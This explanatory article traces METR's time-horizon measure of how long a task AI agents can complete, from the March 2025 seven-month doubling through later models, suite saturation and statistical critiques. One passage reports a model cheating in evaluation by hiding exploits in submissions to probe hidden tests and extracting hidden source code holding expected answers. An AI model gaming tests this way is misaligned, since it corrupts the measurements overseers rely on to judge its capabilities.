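# METR's seven-month doubling of AI task horizons, and how the claim held up

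## March 2025: how METR measured the seven-month doubling

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the measure in March 2025. It reported that the time horizon of the best models, on a collection of mostly software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People have concluded from this result that growth is exponential and that each doubling takes seven months. They also quote the horizons of particular models in minutes or hours, and many believe the trend holds for real work. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others because of how METR measured the trend.

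Developers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which each model earns a percentage score. Benchmarks become outdated quickly because most cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models score near zero for a while, improve, and then solve almost everything. At that last stage, which researchers call saturation, scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Scores from 2019 and 2025 usually come from different tests and have no common scale. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the work, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the group wanted a single y-axis for the whole period.

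Models beat experts on exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of 19 March 2025, suggests that this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. The time a task takes a human roughly indicates how much stringing together it requires. Rein adds that the measure deliberately sets expertise aside by recording how long a task takes someone who already has the relevant training, however rare that training is.

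### The tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven more came from RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), for the study. These are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed them to extend the trend back to 2019, because GPT-3 scored zero on every task in the other two sets.

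One task of about three seconds is to pick the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for simulating stock trades by writing custom code for a graphics chip, with a target of a thirtyfold improvement.

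All the tasks are computer work, and most are programming. Rein told AXRP that METR chose them because the dangers that most concern it involve software, cybersecurity and AI research, because developers were focusing on the same fields, and because a program can check the answers. Rein conceded that a measure based on the field developers favour will overstate what models can do elsewhere.

### Timing people

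To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt them while being timed. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR recorded their screens and audio to guard against cheating. This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for the SWAA tasks, so METR's own staff answered those in a web app that stopped the timer when they chose an answer. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For 21 HCAST tasks, they used researchers' estimates instead.

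A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Completion times have a long tail of slow attempts and look roughly symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, so the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. It also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

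Leaving out the failed attempts is harder to defend. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had little to do with difficulty, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task they could finish, and some people lacked the expertise for their task. But those who finish a hard task are likely to be faster than those who don't. The human times for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, may therefore be too short, which would make the models look weaker than they are. Kwa and colleagues also computed a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were a model, and got about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours a task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because of the same pay incentives and gaps in expertise.

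The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found a problem specific to short tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer took a quarter to three quarters of the time.

### Running and scoring the models

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Most of the models used a very simple scaffold in which the model writes a command, receives the output, and repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools in that scaffold, so METR gave it one in which the model proposes six candidate actions, scores them and executes the best. The scaffolds had no task-specific tuning, apart from a plain question-and-answer prompt for the SWAA tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, could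 not run in a scaffold because it can't process enough text at once, so METR assigned it zeros on all the longer tasks.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the passing threshold at human level. For HCAST, the threshold was the target the baseliners had aimed for, and for RE-Bench it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

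The time a task takes people was a good predictor of whether models could complete it. According to METR, the models of early 2025 passed almost every task that takes people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each model METR then fitted a curve that predicts success from human time. With t for the task's human time, the predicted chance of success is

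P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are the two numbers that best fit that model's record. At t = h the fraction t/h equals 1, so the chance is one half whatever β may be, and h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. To get the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t: the term (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

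A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, t/h is 4, so the model's predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Kwa and colleagues estimated similar horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the March paper. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15.

The curve resembles those of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, with one large difference. Exam designers estimate how hard a question is from the answers people give. METR fixed the difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, which keeps the result in minutes and hours but also means that any error in the human times passes into the horizon. Similar tasks form families, and a task from a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so that 16 variants of one puzzle count for as much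 as four unrelated tasks. (In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting step that had mattered mainly for newer models.)

A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The most common misreading, which METR (2026) listed first among several misunderstandings, is that an AI can work alone for one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish an hour-long task in a fraction of that time. Keeping a model busy for longer also doesn't lengthen its horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have split them up.

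The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of passing any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend

In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a graph, and the slope gives the doubling time. In the March version, they found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, means growing about 3.3-fold a year. The ends of the interval correspond to about 4.4-fold and 2.8-fold a year.

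The end points alone give roughly the same doubling time, without any regression. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes, a factor of about 1,800, or nearly eleven doublings in six years.

The straight line on a logarithmic scale, which represents exponential growth, fits very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be perfect). Linear and hyperbolic growth both fit poorly. But the line is based on only about a dozen models, and its early part depends on the SWAA tasks. Few tasks lie between those and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at around four minutes, so horizons in that gap are hard to measure. As a check, METR dropped SWAA, fitted the trend to the 2023 to 2025 models alone and projected it backwards, and the projection agreed with the older results. The data cannot rule out more complicated shapes, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential,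 and so does mildly faster-than-exponential growth.

METR trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with too many easy ones would lengthen every model's horizon together, raising the whole trend line without changing its slope. METR later said that the uncertainty for individual models is large, often a factor of two in either direction. Even for the slope, METR claimed less than the statistical interval might suggest, saying only that it was fairly confident of between one and four doublings a year.

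The choice of 50% made little difference to the trend. In the March version, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost exactly the same rate, every 213 days.

METR had already noticed that recent progress looked faster. In the revised paper, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or nearly sixfold growth a year. METR suggested that developers had begun training models specifically to take many actions in sequence, but left open whether the faster pace would last or was a one-time gain. It put little confidence in the shorter figure because it had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025.

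Kwa and colleagues published that revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, with the word "Software" added to the title. It includes OpenAI's o3, which had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The overall doubling time hardly changed, at 207 days with an interval of 166 to 240, but o3 was significantly above the long-run trend line. Kwa and colleagues write in the abstract that the trend may have accelerated since 2024.

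METR classified 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, which gives some idea of what had improved. The GPT-4 model got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 cases, while o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, though o1 was failing on harder tasks than the older model.

### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself, whether a mistake is irreversible, and whether the solver has to seek out information. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and cleaner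 groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This comparison covers only METR's suite, in which even the messiest tasks are still fairly clean.

The penalty may be overstated, since METR picked the factors partly because it expected them to trouble current models. In one small experiment, METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, because the original wording had led it to search for a phrase that did not appear in the file.

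A second test used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects that includes estimates of how long each takes a human to fix. The doubling time on this benchmark was only about 70 days, and the time estimates are a likely cause. They are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, which METR's baseliners had not done. Four bugs rated at under 15 minutes took the baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than estimated, the weaker models' measured horizons are too short and the trend is too steep.

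The gap between insiders and newcomers was larger when METR tried a handful of real issues from its own code repository. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A missing-folder error that took a maintainer five minutes to fix took a contractor 81. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a one-hour horizon may represent only a few minutes of work for someone who knows the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of the human in its definition as a new hire or a freelancer.

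### Extrapolating to a month

Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the trend to when models would have a 50% horizon of one working month, which they set at 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful at around that point, once they have absorbed the context of the job. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours is a 170-fold increase, or about 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that would take a little over four years from early 2025, until mid-2029. The March paper gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031. The revised version has a central estimate of mid-2029, and allows for a date as early as the start of 2027 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

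An error in the starting level shifts these forecast dates surprisingly little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same point, which METR estimates would take about two years. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates much more. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, METR calculates that halving the level would delay the one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

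The published range covers noise in the data and some choices of method. It doesn't cover future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which METR says account for most of its uncertainty. METR expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat and better training for long tasks to speed it up. It thought that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and that the remaining doublings would then come faster than the trend line implies.

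## April 2025 to November 2026: what newer models scored

METR's central forecast of a one-month horizon in mid-2029 assumed that the doubling time would stay near seven months. Over the next year and a half, the best models improved considerably faster than that. By spring 2026, they could complete so much of METR's task suite that it no longer gave a usable horizon estimate for the strongest of them.

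### From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5

The first results looked like a modest speed-up. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) compared this with METR's earlier figures of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon had risen only from 20 to 25 minutes.

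Some observers had thought a much larger jump was possible because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Another LessWrong author, ryan_greenblatt (2025), wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen fairly good arguments for progress fast enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by that August. After GPT-5, the same author saw faster progress but no very large jumps, and estimated a doubling time of about 135 days during 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

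Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, less than four months after GPT-5, then doubled GPT-5's horizon. METR estimated its horizon on the original suite at 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 minutes to 21 hours. The upper end is so high because the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate drops to one half.

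The table gives horizons in hours, with 95% intervals in brackets. TH1 is the original suite from March 2025, and TH1.1 is the enlarged version METR introduced in January 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
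| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | 12.0 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | not measured | no reliable figure |

The TH1.1 figures for the first four models predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to a fifth.

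### The enlarged suite of January 2026

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 existing tasks, changing the description, the human time or both. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. That narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. The upper limit for Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But a smaller share of the long tasks had measured human times. METR had timed people on five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and estimated the times for the rest.

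METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its in-house software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch could have changed the scores, so METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems. The horizons hardly differed. For example, o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Most of the changes in the published horizons therefore came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs.

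Some of those changes were large. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimates for o3 show how imprecise a single model's horizon can be. METR first gave it 92 minutes, then about 110 in the revised paper, and 121 on TH1.1. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found individual horizons much less robust than doubling times.

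Since older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper. METR compared three periods:

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the TH1.1 figure for 2019 onwards combines those three models' old horizons with the new ones for later models.

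Doubling every 131 days means growing nearly sevenfold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing about seventeenfold. Part of this speed comes from the choice of tasks, because the two suites give different rates over the same years. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The TH1.1 rate since 2023 lies inside the interval of 129 to 211 days that METR had calculated on TH1. This is weak reassurance, because that interval estimates how much the rate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

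The speed-up also appears without the new tasks, however. On the original suite, the doubling time shortens from 196 days to 165 and then 109 as older models are excluded.

The long-run average doubling time can be near seven months even if recent doublings are much faster, because the average includes several slow years. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon went from two seconds to 320 minutes, which is about 13 doublings. Roughly half of them came in the four years up to the first GPT-4, in March 2023, and took about 220 days each. The rest took about 150 days each, over two years and eight months. The average over the whole period was 187 days, close to METR's fitted figure. If the faster pace continues, the average will keep falling, but slowly, because the early years still count. The recent rate is a better guide to how long the next doubling will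 take, though it rests on fewer models.

### Testing the seven-month rate as a forecast

Models released after METR fitted its March 2025 trend can be used to test it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Doubling every 212 days from its release gives 1.7 hours for GPT-5, 2.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6, while METR measured 3.6, 5.3 and 12 hours. The trend gives 3.8 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the only METR evidence to compare with this is a warning, posted the day it added the model, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the model's measurement was above 16 hours, as the timing suggests, the forecast was too low by more than a factor of four.

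A single model is a noisy starting point for a forecast, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend. A straight line fitted to the horizons from the March paper gives about 40 minutes for late February 2025. Forecasts that start there are less accurate, at 1.6 hours for Opus 4.5, 2.1 for Opus 4.6 and 2.5 for Mythos Preview. The measured horizon was more than three times the forecast for Opus 4.5 and nearly six times the forecast for Opus 4.6.

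Measurement error could explain the gap for Opus 4.5. On the original suite, the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.3 hours, well inside the interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. It is harder to explain away Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above 3.1, and would mean that the horizon had doubled about every 144 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the later models in the table for which METR has a figure also came in above the forecast, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent and the old rate still held. (They are not fully independent, because every model faced the same tasks.)

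METR's tentative alternative, the doubling time of 143 days it had found among 2024 models, was more accurate, so METR had been right to suspect that the trend was speeding up. That rate gives 3.8 hours for Opus 4.5 and a little over five for Opus 4.6. Both forecasts are still low, but the second is at the edge of the interval.

### The suite runs out

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses. Because the benchmark was nearly saturated, the interval around the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would be no better than Opus 4.5, and at the high end it could do a task that takes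 a person more than a week and a half of full-time work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, reached the same view of TH1.1 only weeks after TH1.1 was released and called for still longer tasks.

At this level, statistical details that had barely mattered before began to affect the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting code included a regularisation term, a penalty on steep curves that made every success curve somewhat flatter than the data warranted. Strong models pass most tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made their horizons too long. Weak models' horizons came out too short. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023, so the mistake had little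 effect on the overall trend.

In the same analysis, METR found that strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the curve. When METR altered the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

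A handful of tasks had a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the difference is 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts, depending on the task, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published problems, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks that involve optimising a score. METR concluded that the drop was probably an example of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All these variations stay within the published interval, but they make it hard to treat "12 hours" as more than a rough estimate.

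METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice on its results page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a horizon much beyond 16 hours would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR can still use the suite to show that a model is strong, but not to determine which of two such models is stronger.

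A different difficulty appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before its release. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol once hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained, and another time extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold, though it thought the scaffold's prompts could also influence the rate. Whether a cheating attempt counts as a failure or a success matters most on long tasks, because there are few other attempts to balance it.

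By September METR was assessing new models in other ways. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning that a program can't easily check, using a collection of conceptual arguments rated for quality.

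### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR extended its time horizon measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

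The horizon now reaches about a working week. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing reporting by The Information, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would now be about eight hours.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the TH1.1 doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It supports the faster recent pace but gives no sign that growth has sped up again. The doubling time METR published in March 2025 was seven months, though some coverage of the update attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart. Four months is close to the TH1.1 figure since 2023.

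The human times behind the new result are less reliable than those of 2025. Most are estimates, as Faisal reports, understandably, since timing one person on one task could take weeks. If the estimates were off by the same proportion at every task length, the doubling time would not change. But if people overestimate long tasks proportionally more than short ones, the trend comes out too steep. For example, if the week-long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, while the one-hour times are right, there would be one fewer doubling between them than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be longer.

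The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that the METR staff who rated the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Faisal also reports that no design was good enough for METR to use, but that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Opus 5.5 could have cleared the bar without producing a usable design if METR's bar was lower than its standard for adopting one. Either way, the models had improved at designing evaluations, though far less convincingly than at long programming tasks.

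Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference. It works best where a computer can mark thousands of attempts automatically, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because judging them may take months and the verdict may still be disputed. This also makes such tasks hard to measure. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has only a few of them so far, too few to say how quickly models are improving at them.

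## Criticisms of the method, 2025 to 2026, and METR's replies

Critics have questioned nearly every step of the method, including the timing of human attempts, the fitted curve, the choice of tasks and the automatic scoring. Most of their objections affect the estimates of individual models' horizons, but fewer affect the estimated doubling time, which changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

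### Human times

METR understates the horizons by leaving out failed human attempts, but it also overstates them by timing people who don't know the code. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that estimates how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. METR treats each time as exactly known, whereas ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, the small number of people timed on each task and the guessed values. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model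 with a published horizon of five hours could have a true one of about two hours, or of more than eleven.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. If they did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and models would be improving faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

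METR had already looked at random error in the human times. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This error overstates the time horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too long by chance.

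To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Overall, Barry estimates a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, though anything from zero to 60% is possible. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so the correction would also make recent growth look somewhat slower.

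Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the March 2025 paper, defended METR's choices in a January 2026 statement for METR. Kwa stands by leaving out failed attempts, but agrees that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%. But the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the long-run doubling time would change by only about 8%.

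That defence is weaker for short periods. Kwa cites a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the estimated times of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 doubled only about 2.4 times, so an error of one doubling would greatly change the estimated growth rate.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The result depends heavily on the human success rates, which METR considers artificially low. It is also sensitive to small changes. Human and AI success rates both fall as tasks get longer, and when the two curves lie close together, a slight improvement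 in one moves their crossing point a long way.

### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for a given model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption in October 2026. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then compared those estimates with human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

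Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's best version did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the result matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where its minutes are misleading. They also warn that the range above 30 hours could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. The week-long horizons METR published a month later are in that range.

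In a note for METR, Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model's curve the same steepness. Barry concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss says METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. The unusually hard tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the unusually easy ones raise it. Moss and Barry disagree even about the direction of the error. Moss expects the error to shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it affects all models alike. The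 objection in the title is more serious for the claim of exponential growth, because other growth curves also fit METR's data.

How quickly success falls with length matters most to people who need much better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

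P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day project has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day project, because it must succeed on both days. The horizon for a success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds. At one doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

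Ord's formula has one adjustable number per model where METR's has two, and by Ord's account it fits the data about equally well. It also suggests that agents may fail at long tasks because these consist of many steps, all of which must succeed, and because agents may be bad at recovering from early mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%.

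Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. Its parameter k equals 1 if the rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that the constant rate was probably wrong. If the rate falls, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of three seconds.

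Ord left open whether the Weibull curve was right. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

In November, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a success curve alone can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in every ten minutes of human time. It succeeds on 75% of ten-minute tasks, 62.5% of 20-minute tasks and about 56% of 30-minute tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to drop from 25% in the first ten minutes to 17% in the next ten and 10% in the ten after that. This happens only because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the half on which the agent never fails.

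Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, a model would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Difficulty therefore varies a lot between tasks of the same length. Using data from repeated attempts, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five strong models on the original suite, it seemed to rise. But on TH1.1 this pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a longer run of a short one, and testing that would require versions of the same task at several lengths.

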